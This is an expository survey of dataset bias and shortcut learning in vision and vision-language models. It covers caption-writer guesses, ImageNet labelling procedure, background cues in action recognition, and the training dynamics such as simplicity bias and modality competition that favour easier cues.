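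A guess that only one writer makes is mostly noise. Van Miltenburg is more concerned about guesses that many writers share, because they can consistently bias the data. If captions regularly describe the man in a pair as the boss, a model can learn to do the same for pictures with no sign of rank. The word "boss" in a caption would then also help predict that the picture shows a man, as an annotation artifact would.

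*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports these guesses throughout its Dutch and German captions as well. Writers often took a woman with an infant to be the mother. For one picture, writers in English, Dutch and German all suggested that the woman was the grandmother. One German writer described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. Collecting several captions per picture should dilute an unusual guess like that one, but not a guess that most writers make.

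COCO's rules exclude some speculation, such as what a person might say or what happened before the picture was taken, but do not mention relationships, jobs or gender. The ban on proper names may encourage guesses about gender, because "man" and "woman" are the obvious replacements. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) examines unwarranted guesses about gender in captions and also identifies other flaws in COCO's gender annotations. Under the stricter ImageInWords guidelines, annotators should include only details they can work out from visual cues.

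### Time pressure

Vo's suggestion about time pressure is plausible, since a familiar opening saves effort, but Vo cites no experiment to support it. Chen and colleagues do not mention pay or time limits when describing how they collected the COCO captions. Chan, Devlin, Misra and van Miltenburg all analysed finished captions without varying pay, speed or workload, so none of them tested the claim directly.

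Garg and colleagues recorded how long annotators took. Writing a description separately took about 800 seconds and produced about 170 words. When three annotators improved the same description in turn, the result was 20% longer and took 30% less time. The shorter time did not reduce detail, but the annotators were editing an existing text and were not under time pressure. A direct test of whether time pressure makes annotators use the same phrases would give two groups the same pictures and instructions, set a deadline for only one group, and count the phrases shared within each group.

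The ImageInWords records suggest that annotators influence one another. Over the project, the overlap in wording between the first and second versions of a description roughly doubled, while the same pool of annotators read and edited one another's work. Garg and colleagues regard the greater overlap as a sign of quality, but it could also mean that the annotators had settled on the same phrases.

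### Captions written by models

Captions written by models still contain stock phrases, though different ones from those in human captions. The clearest counts come from old captioning systems. Devlin and colleagues tested several of these systems on COCO images for which 99.4% of the human captions were unique.

| Writer | Unique captions | Captions also found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
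| People | 99.4% | 4.8% |
| System that detects likely words, then arranges them | 47.0% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent neural network | 33.1% | 60.3% |

One of the network's captions was "a close up of a plate of food", which fits many pictures. Other outputs in the paper include "a large bed sitting in a bedroom" and a slice of pizza "sitting on top of it". The systems took this wording from people but used it for far more pictures than people did.

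These figures are from 2015, so they are weak evidence of how often current models repeat themselves. In Proebsting and Poliak's more recent experiment, GPT-4 also repeated itself more than people did. However, GPT-4 was rewriting captions without seeing the photographs, so the result may not apply to models that describe pictures.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined eight widely used video datasets, some captioned by people, such as MSR-VTT, and others by models, such as ShareGPT4Video. They found subjective descriptions that call a scene "inspiring" or "informative", which they attribute to a lack of clear instructions. They discuss the eight datasets together, so their findings do not show that this wording is particular to models. They also note that subjective wording varies between annotators, which makes it less useful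 as a clue than a phrase that everyone uses.

Many newer captions are written by both humans and models. Garg and colleagues gave their annotators drafts by PaLI-3, a vision-language model, and regularly retrained the model on the finished descriptions. After as few as 3,000 examples, the average length of its drafts rose from 15 words to more than 150. The model learned from the annotators' style while they edited its drafts, so phrases could spread in either direction.

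Cen and colleagues go further and have a model write the captions. The model drafts a caption from details that people have labelled, experts explain what is wrong or missing, and the model revises it. The guidelines allow only observable details, which should exclude words like "inspiring". But the experts mainly check facts, so they have nothing to correct in a stock phrase that is accurate.

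## Labelling habits and background cues in image and action recognition

Devlin and colleagues traced part of the repetition in COCO's captions to the choice of photographs. Similar patterns occur in datasets whose labels are just the names of objects or actions. Some come from how the makers chose the images and others from how they assigned the labels.

### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset an image came from. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, using basic descriptions of each image, such as a tiny thumbnail. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time. If all 12 datasets were random samples of the same visual world, no classifier could beat the 8% expected from guessing.

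Some datasets had different aims, so one contained more city streets and another more countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the dataset-identification test using only cars cut out of the images in five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

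These differences affected recognition. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images containing cars and scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above the rest. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Shortcuts don't explain all of such a gap, because some test sets are harder. A person classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC dataset even did better on the other datasets than on PASCAL VOC.

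Torralba and Efros suggest four causes of dataset bias. Dataset makers select certain kinds of image, photographers frame objects in similar ways, and labellers use different names for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". The fourth cause is the choice of images without the object. For example, if few of the images without cars show roads, a classifier can identify the images with cars by detecting roads.

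Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger collections of web images. Their main experiment used YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, two collections of images with text from the wider web. They trained a neural network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the correct collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, though they could browse the training images for as long as they liked.

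The test images were new, so memorisation does not explain this result. Liu and He also divided YFCC at random into three artificial "datasets". A network could memorise which of the three each training image belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images.

### Content or image size?

The network might still have used technical traces, such as those from file compression. Liu and He tried to remove these by blurring the images, adding noise, changing the colours or reducing the resolution. Accuracy was 68.4% even at 32 by 32 pixels, and they concluded that the network used more than technical traces.

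Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. Images in the three collections have different original sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested whether networks use these traces by generating 1,000 textures without recognisable content, each 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from each assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp.

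They also shrank each real image, enlarged it again and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on the differences scored 88–89%, slightly more than the 84–87% scored by networks trained on the complete images. This is strong evidence that fine detail is enough to identify the dataset, but weaker evidence about size alone, because shrinking an image can also remove the outlines of objects.

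Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the dataset names. Even with the best possible matching of groups to datasets, only 47% of the images were in the right group. They conclude that the datasets differ little in content, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Sorting by content picks up the largest differences, such as those between animals and buildings, and may miss smaller ones that still identify a dataset. When they trained a simple classifier to predict the dataset from the same descriptions of content, it scored 67%.

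Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, provide better evidence about differences in content. They used a vision-language model to caption every image, then trained a text classifier to name the dataset from the caption alone. The classifier was right 63.8% of the time with one-sentence captions and 66.1% with paragraph-long ones. A network trained on the images themselves scored 82.0%. YFCC had more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp had more digital graphics. A caption is unlikely to reveal how an image was resized, so the collections must differ in content as well as in technical traces.

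Success at identifying which dataset an image came from shows that each dataset has a recognisable signature. A network trained for another task, such as recognising cars, does not necessarily use that signature, which is useful for the task only if it helps predict the label.

### When the source predicts the label

About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007 carried a source tag, a small line of text naming where the photograph came from. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, mapped which parts of each picture contributed most to a classifier's output. For these horses, the map highlighted the tag. With the tag removed, the classifier no longer labelled the picture "horse". Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the output to "horse".

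The classifier used a method that predates the widespread use of neural networks. Its test score did not reveal its reliance on the tag, because the test pictures came from the same sources and many of the horse pictures among them also had the tag. The tag was a shortcut but not an annotation artifact, since it was already in the photographs when they were collected.

A similar problem occurred with chest X-rays. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on scans from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could identify which system a scan came from almost perfectly, partly from metal markers that staff place beside the patient.

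Knowing the hospital was therefore very useful for predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a scan with pneumonia above one without it. Ranking scans only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital system gave the right order 86% of the time. The trained network was right 93% of the time on new scans from the same two systems, but about 82% of the time on scans from a third. Different patients and equipment may explain part of the drop, so its size isn't an exact measure of how much the network relied on the hospital.

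Brain MRI scans also contain signs of which dataset they came from. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues in which a classifier identified a scan's source dataset with 71.5% accuracy. This is a risk for diagnosis only if the illness is more common in some of the datasets than in others.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet has more than a million images in 1,000 classes and was for years the main benchmark for image recognition. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, describe how its makers assigned the labels:

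1. They chose class names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
2. They entered each name and its synonyms into several image search engines, sometimes with a broader term added, as in "whippet dog". The class they were searching for became the candidate label of every image they found.
3. They showed crowdworkers a description of the class and a grid of candidate images. The workers selected every image that contained the object, with instructions to ignore clutter.
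4. They kept an image if a convincing majority of the workers had selected it.

ImageNet's workers confirmed proposed labels rather than choosing them. They did not know what the other classes were, and many could not have told the dataset's 24 terrier breeds apart.

Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same yes-or-no question about 10,000 of the images, using other plausible labels as well as the official one. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Workers accepted far fewer labels when they saw the options side by side. Paullada and colleagues describe a later attempt to rebuild ImageNet by the original method, in which changing the required level of agreement produced very different datasets.

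Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes. The label depended on which object the makers had been searching for when they found the image. In 650 of these 2,156 images, most workers thought the labelled object was not the main one.

### Models that fit the labelling procedure

When workers and the official label disagreed about an image's main object, models still predicted the official label more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. People tend to regard the uniform as the main object in a picture of a soldier wearing one. But pictures in ImageNet's "military uniform" class rarely include the helmet, while those in its "pickelhaube" class often include a uniform, so "pickelhaube" is the better guess when both are visible.

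This is an annotation artifact, like "nobody" in SNLI, because the choice between two correct labels follows a pattern that comes from how the makers built the dataset.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) estimated how much models gained from such patterns. They relabelled ImageNet's validation images, allowing several labels per image, and calculated the expected accuracy of a hypothetical model that picks one of an image's valid labels at random. For an image that shows a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, this model would give the official label a quarter of the time. Its expected accuracy across the "desktop computer" class was 29.9%, while two of the best models of the time scored 71.1%.

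Beyer and colleagues attribute a significant part of the progress on ImageNet to labelling biases. But random choice is a low standard, because a model that always named the most prominent object would also beat it if the official label usually referred to that object. Naming the most prominent object would be a reasonable way to recognise things. Prominence cannot explain the pickelhaube result, though, because workers thought the uniform was the main object.

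A comparison across models also supports Beyer and colleagues' argument. Among the weaker half of the models they tested, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the official labels came with about 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Later improvements thus had less to do with recognising what was in the picture, although the best models already matched the new labels more often than the official labels did.

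Giving each image a single label can make models look worse as well as better. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was about 10 points lower on images with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when they counted the name of any object in the image as correct.

### Scenes that predict the action

In videos, the setting often reveals the action. Skiing takes place on snow, and most people in a swimming pool are swimming. These regularities are real, but they let a model name the action without recognising what the person is doing. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that models may favour backgrounds because backgrounds usually take up more of the image than the foreground object.

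Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, proposed a way to measure how much a dataset rewards such cues. They train a classifier on one kind of information, such as the scene, and compare its accuracy with chance:

bias = log (accuracy from the scene alone / accuracy by chance)

A bias of zero means that the scene alone predicts the action no better than chance. In an invented dataset with 50 equally common actions, chance accuracy is 2%. If a classifier that uses only the scene scores 40%, its accuracy is 20 times chance and the bias, with a base-2 logarithm, is about 4.3. Li and colleagues also built Diving48, a dataset of 48 kinds of competitive dive. The pool and the board look much the same for every dive, so a model has to distinguish the take-offs, somersaults and twists.

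In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) wanted models to recognise actions in unusual places. Part of their method trains a model to be less confident about the action when the people in a video are masked, because the model then has only the surroundings to go on. This summary of the method comes from Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*.

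Another approach is to test models on actions without their usual setting. Weinzaepfel and Rogez did this with *Mimetics* (2019), a collection of videos of people miming actions, with labels from Kinetics, a large dataset of human actions. For instance, someone might pretend to bowl in a living room. The mime usually has no ball either, so a low score may reflect the missing object.

### Answers from a single frame

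A model that relies on the scene hardly needs a whole video, since one frame shows where the action takes place. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) built a system that takes a few frames, without their order, and picks one to answer from. It did about as well as the best systems of the time, or better, on several benchmarks for answering questions about videos or finding a video that matches a description.

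Picking a good frame is useful work, so this doesn't mean that any frame would do. One frame is enough to tell what colour somebody's coat is, but a single-frame solution is a shortcut when the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can follow events over time.

Temporal-50 is a set of 50 action classes that people found hard to recognise when the video frames were shuffled, which suggests that these actions depend on time. Kobayashi and colleagues tested TimeSformer, a video recognition network from 2021, on the 32 classes that came from Kinetics. Its accuracy was 80.9% on the original videos. When they erased the people and filled in the gaps, it still classified about 62% of the videos correctly, or 77% of the original accuracy. When they kept the people and replaced everything else with a single colour, it kept only 23% of the original accuracy.

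On UCF101, another standard set of action videos, the same network kept 69% of its accuracy without the people. Kobayashi and colleagues also compared 13 UCF101 classes that people find hard to recognise without several frames with 13 that remain easy when the frames are shuffled. Without the people, the network kept 79% of its accuracy on the first group and 66% on the second, so it depended more on the background in the first. A network may therefore make little use of the motion that people need to recognise an action.

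Both altered versions of the videos are imperfect tests. Erasing the people leaves their equipment behind, so the "background" can include a guitar or a bicycle. A person in front of a plain colour looks unlike anything in the training videos, which probably lowers scores on the people-only version.

### Background reliance in recent models

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, December 2025) compared several kinds of model on videos that combine a person from one clip with the background of another. In one example, somebody eats ice cream on a basketball court. A model can name the person's action, the action that belongs to the background, or something else.

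CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, and the newer SigLIP2 chose from 400 labels using only the middle frame of each video. CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of the videos and the action associated with the background in 15.1%. SigLIP2 did no better, at 4.1% and 20.0%. Distinctive settings had the strongest effect. With a weather forecast background, CLIP chose "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time, whatever the person was doing. Backgrounds from clarinet videos never led it to choose "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many kinds of places.

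Zhou and colleagues also gave the models five options: the person's action, the background's action and three other actions chosen at random. This let them include two sizes of InternVL3, a vision-language model from 2025. The table shows how often each model chose the first two options.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a conventional video classifier | 35.8% | 55.4% |
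| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% |

InternVL3 relied on the background less than the other models, but even the larger version chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's. It did better than the smaller version almost entirely because it chose the three unrelated actions less often, in about 6% of the videos rather than 11%. Extra frames reduced background errors more than the larger model size did. When Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3 more frames, it chose the person's action more often and the background's less often.

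Cutting out a person and pasting them into another scene can blur or distort them, which would make the background relatively easier to recognise. The mimed videos in Mimetics avoid this problem. Choosing from five options on these videos, CLIP scored 46.8% and the larger, newer InternVL3 scored 66.6%, so InternVL3 was also better at recognising the actions of real people in unusual settings. Stronger models released since InternVL3 may rely on the background less.

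## Why training favours the easier cue

A model may recognise skiing by the snow even though the skier's movements are a more reliable cue. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the errors on the training examples. Early on, using the cue that is easiest to extract usually reduces errors fastest.

### A worked example

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show the effect. In this invented dataset, each item has a label y of +1 or −1 and two cues. The text cue x₁ is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with the label in 90% of items. The visual cue x₂ always agrees with the label but is ten times smaller, at +0.1 or −0.1. The model computes a score from two weights and outputs +1 if the score is positive:

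s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Training starts with both weights at zero and reduces the average of log(1 + exp(−ys)), which is cross-entropy, the error measure that most neural network classifiers use. For each item, let e = 1 / (1 + exp(ys)), the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. With a step size of 1, each training step adds the average of e × y × x₁ to the text weight and the average of e × y × x₂ to the visual weight.

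At the start, e is 0.5 for every item. The first step changes the text weight by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40 and the visual weight by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The difference is even larger in the score, because the model multiplies each weight by its cue again, so the text cue moves the score by 0.4 and the visual cue moves it by 0.005.

| Step | Text weight | Visual weight | Error where cues agree | Error where cues disagree | Next change to visual weight |
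|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.019 |
| about 1,000 | 1.42 | 14.2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

After 20 steps, the text cue decides every answer and the model is right 90% of the time. The items where the cues agree now have small errors, so they do little to increase the visual weight. Their contribution to each change in that weight has fallen from 0.045 to 0.010. Without the text cue, the same model would have been right on every item after a single step, since any positive visual weight gives the correct sign.

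Longer training does recover the visual cue. Every item still pushes the visual weight up a little, and the items where the cues disagree also push the text weight down. After about 1,000 steps, the visual cue outweighs the text cue and accuracy rises to 100%. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of what training favours when several solutions fit the data, describes a general result consistent with this. Training a linear model tends towards the solution that leaves the widest gap between the two labels. In this example, that solution uses only the visual cue.

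The recovery depends on the 10% of items where the cues disagree. If the text cue were always right, the two weights would grow in a fixed ratio of ten to one, and the visual cue would supply about 1% of the score however long training lasted. Stopping early would also prevent the recovery, and a penalty on large weights could too, because the visual weight has to become more than ten times the text weight. A large network could instead memorise the items that the text cue gets wrong.

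### Simplicity bias

In the logistic regression, the easier cue is the larger one. A cue can also be easier because it requires a simpler rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs to separate the labels. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie on one side of a cue's range and all negative examples on the other. If the labels alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

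One dataset joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. The digit 0 always appeared with a car and 1 with a truck, so either half of the image revealed the label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between images had no effect on the networks' outputs, but randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the networks classified them with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on them alone.

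The networks also preferred a simple cue when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple cue could predict 95% of the labels and each complex cue could predict all of them. Small networks ignored the complex cues and scored 94–95% on new examples, even after Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the same networks scored 100%.

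Unlike the logistic regression, the networks did not recover. They correctly classified at least 98% of the training examples, including most of those that the simple cue misclassifies. They had presumably memorised these exceptions, which removed the errors from which they could have learned the complex cues.

Shah and colleagues proved that simplicity bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer trained on two cues, one simple and one with three bands. The weights for the three-band cue barely moved from their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such work relied on partly artificial datasets because it had no general definition of a "feature". They define the term, but again for networks with one hidden layer.

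### Gradient starvation

The shrinking changes to the visual weight in the worked example are a case of gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where a frequent cue slowed the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one cue in the training data and z₂ the trained network's response to another cue. The first cue starves the second if

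dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that when the training examples link two cues, strengthening the stronger cue makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. Their proof relies on assumptions that make the network behave almost like a linear model.

They also trained a small network on points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network ignored the vertical position. Longer training, other training algorithms and several standard ways of preventing overfitting didn't change this. As in the logistic regression with a text cue that is always right, no errors were left for the second cue to correct.

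The effect also appeared when an ordinary image network was trained to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall, but only about 40% on blond men, its worst group. Hair colour is visible in the pictures, so the network had a more reliable cue than gender.

In another experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images, and reversed most of the matches in the test images. The network scored 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey digits. This is weaker evidence that networks prefer unreliable cues, because colour was the more reliable cue during training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict only 75% of them.

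Gradient starvation can also be useful when the strong cue works on new data, because ignoring weaker cues may prevent a network from learning accidental patterns.

### Predictivity and availability

A cue's "strength" in this theory combines how reliable it is with how easy it is to use. Hermann and colleagues separate these into predictivity, the probability that the cue gives the right label on its own, and availability, how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. In the logistic regression, the text cue has a predictivity of 0.9 and the visual cue 1, but the text cue is more available.

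Hermann and colleagues generated datasets with two cues and varied each property separately. They compared every network with the best possible statistical classifier, which also makes some use of a less reliable cue if that cue adds information. They counted a network's reliance on that cue as shortcut bias only where it exceeded the classifier's.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. When the experimenters made one cue 64 times as large as the other, networks relied on it too much, even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. In an image version, the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network favoured the colour of the larger shape even when it was less predictive. This supports the experimenters' suggestion that models rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds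 are large.

Their theory gives a rule for the trade-off in very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, a common non-linear building block. The trained network is more sensitive to cue 1 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here, a is a cue's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For cues that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28. By this rule, the less reliable cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The proof uses several approximations, so the exact threshold may not apply to other networks.

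The same analysis shows no availability bias in linear networks. This is consistent with the worked example, even though logistic regression is linear. The theorem concerns the result of training, and the model in the example relies more heavily on the text cue only for a time.

### Competition between two inputs

In a multimodal network, the easier cue may belong to one kind of input, or modality. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that a network relies on the modality it can learn from fastest and then largely stops learning from the other. They studied networks with one branch for each modality and connections that pass information between the branches. To measure dependence on modality m₁, they replaced the information it sends to the other branch with an average:

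u(m₁ | m₀) = (accuracy with m₁ − accuracy without m₁) / accuracy with m₁

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour. The network therefore depended almost entirely on depth.

Wu and colleagues found imbalances on three datasets, none of which included text. As a control, they gave networks two copies of the same input. The imbalance then had no consistent direction across many runs, which suggests that differences between modalities caused the consistent preferences.

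An imbalance between modalities sometimes made a network worse than one trained on a single modality. On a digit dataset with a misleading colour cue, the network with two inputs scored 45%, while the network trained on the grey images alone scored 99%. But on 3D objects and hand gestures, the network with two inputs was slightly more accurate than the best network with one.

Chance can also decide which modality a network learns. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses networks that process each modality separately and add the results at the end. For each class, let Γ measure how well the network has learned a modality's cue. Early in training, Γ grows at a rate roughly proportional to Γ² or a higher power of Γ, so a small lead widens rapidly. For example, with invented numbers, if one modality's Γ starts at 0.012 and the other's at 0.010, and each grows at a rate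 of Γ², the second has reached only about 0.057 when the first reaches 1.

Once the network has learned to use one modality, that modality removes most of the errors, and the other stays near its starting level. The network is more likely to learn the stronger cue first, but random starting weights give even a much weaker one some chance. Huang and colleagues also trained a network to classify items from images and text together. It did worse than the better of two networks trained on images alone and text alone, and for some classes it had learned nothing useful from the images.

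*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2024) calculates how long a linear network learns from only one modality before it begins to use the other. This period is longer when the network combines the modalities in a later layer.

### Adding vision to a language model

Many vision-language models start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Developers then attach an image encoder through an adapter, a small network that converts image information into a form the language model can use. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that fail to use one of their modalities, describes this as the standard design of large vision-language models.

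The language model gives text a head start because it may already associate bananas with yellow, and it can process the words of a question before the adapter has learned to pass on useful visual information. In the logistic regression, a comparable head start would be an initial text weight of 2.2, the best value for the text cue alone. The first change to the visual weight would then be 0.018 instead of 0.050. The comparison is loose, because a language model does not begin with the exact patterns of a new visual dataset.

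A model may quickly learn to use words that are strongly associated with a label. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and a smaller version of it on text datasets. The models picked up these words very early in training and learned less common clues later. In 25% of the MultiNLI examples, the word with the most influence on BERT's output was among the 5% of words most associated with a label. That figure is hard to interpret because that 5% includes many very common words, such as "not".

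Pretraining may also help the visual side. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lets a model learn good features for each modality without competition between them, and many image encoders are trained extensively before developers add them to a multimodal model. How much the model learns about images also depends on the training task. Sim and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model trained on about 4 million items to match words to parts of images beat one trained on 129 million items with whole-image captions.

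The survey concludes that text often dominates. In one study it describes, a model navigated using pictures and written directions. Hiding the text sharply reduced its performance, while hiding all the visual input did not. Some of this evidence comes from older models that combine text and images differently, so it doesn't show how much of the imbalance comes from adding vision to an already trained language model.

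### Proofs and large models

The proofs cover much simpler networks than the experiments do. The experiments that varied or measured these effects during training used networks far smaller than current vision-language models.

| Effect | Proved for | Also measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | One hidden layer and two artificial cues | Standard image networks, on digits joined to photographs |
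| Gradient starvation | Very wide, almost linear networks with two cues | A standard image network, on celebrity photographs |
| Availability bias | Very wide two-layer networks, with approximations | A standard image network, on birds and faces |
| Greedy learning | No proof | Networks with two branches, on digits, objects and gestures |
| Modality competition | One-layer networks for each modality | An image-and-text classifier |

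*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) suggests another possible cause of modality collapse, in which a model makes little use of one of its modalities. It traces collapse to neurons that respond to features from several modalities and can therefore entangle information from one with information from another. It also attributes collapse to networks' tendency to represent data with few independent dimensions, a form of simplicity bias. On this account, a network can underuse a modality because of how it stores information, as well as because that modality's cue is slower to learn.

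*Tri-PvP* (2026) looks for bias inside much larger models that accept text, images and audio. The researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer of two such models to detect a bias towards one modality from the model's internal activity. The classifiers could often detect the bias in early layers, so it began before the model produced its answer. In Gemma 4, the signal grew stronger up to the middle or later layers, while in Qwen2.5 it was close to its final level within the first few layers.

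Bias towards images was especially easy to detect, and bias towards audio was the hardest. A language model's earlier training on text therefore does not mean that the model always follows the text when inputs conflict. The classifiers show that a trained model contains information about the bias, but not that the model uses this information or that the order of learning produced it.

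## Guessing the activity from caption words

The verb in a caption could be one of the easy cues that training favours. Vo suggests that models may infer activity labels from words such as "playing" and "riding", even when the picture is ambiguous. Vo presents this as a shortcut researchers have observed in multimodal models, but cites no experiment.

When an activity is guessed from caption words, the fault may lie in the labels or in the model. Dataset makers may take activity labels from captions, so that the caption writer's verb becomes the label and any model trained on the data learns to reproduce it. Alternatively, a model may guess the activity from other words, or from objects it has detected, rather than from what the person is doing.

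A photograph might show a woman standing beside a saddled horse with one hand on the reins. She may be about to mount, may have just dismounted, or may be leading the horse to its stable. Either process could lead to the label "riding" for this picture.

### Labels taken from captions

In *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014) built a captioning system that took its labels directly from COCO captions. They trained a detector for each of the 1,000 most common caption words, including 616 nouns and 176 verbs. When they tested the detectors, they counted a picture as an example of a word if at least one of its five captions contained that word.

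Suppose four people write that a woman is standing with her horse or holding it, and a fifth writes "a woman out riding". The picture then counts as an example of "riding". A detector that reports riding gets credit, while one that correctly finds no rider loses points.

With several captions per picture, such guesses enter the labels more often than they enter any single caption. If each writer independently uses an unjustified verb with probability q, the probability that at least one of five does so is

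1 − (1 − q)⁵

For q = 0.1, this is 41%. Requiring three of the five captions to agree would reduce it to less than 1%, but would also discard many correct labels, because writers often leave out visible things.

Fang and colleagues measured how well the detectors predicted caption words. For one measure, they set each detector to find the same share of the relevant pictures as a human caption writer would, then calculated what percentage of its detections were correct. The table compares nouns and verbs, with all values in percent.

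| Measure | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, random guessing | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Average precision, detectors | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| Correct detections at the human rate | 51.6 | 33.3 |
| Agreement between human writers | 63.8 | 35.0 |

The verb detectors were much less accurate than the noun detectors, but they came close to the level of agreement between people. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from caption writers choosing different verbs for the same scene. Fang and colleagues also treated "run", "ran" and "running" as separate words, which must have lowered agreement further.

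The scores do not show what a detector for "riding" responds to. Fang and colleagues remark that the word may be hard to learn in the abstract but may go with a specific visual pattern, such as a person on a horse. A detector that has learned this pattern would not respond to the woman on the ground, but one that detects only horses would. Both could score well if most of the horses in the test pictures have riders.

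### Verbs chosen from pairs of objects

The same captioning system also guessed activities from patterns in caption wording. After the detectors proposed likely words, a language model trained on captions arranged them into sentences. The model could learn that "running" is more likely than "talking" to follow "horse", or that people sit on chairs more often than they stand on them. Fang and colleagues regard this as common sense that helps correct false detections. In the example of the woman and her horse, it could also lead the system to state that she was riding when it had only weakly detected "riding".

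Sharma, Kumar and Bhandarkar (2016), in *Automated Image Captioning for Rapid Prototyping and Resource Constrained Environments*, dispensed with verb detectors altogether. They wanted a method fast enough for devices such as smartphones, and argued that objects are easier to recognise than actions. Their system worked as follows:

1. It ran detectors for COCO's 80 kinds of object and kept the two most probable objects.
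2. It compared these objects with the 51 most common verbs in COCO captions, using word2vec, a method that represents words as points in space and places words from similar contexts close together.
3. It output the two verbs closest to the objects.

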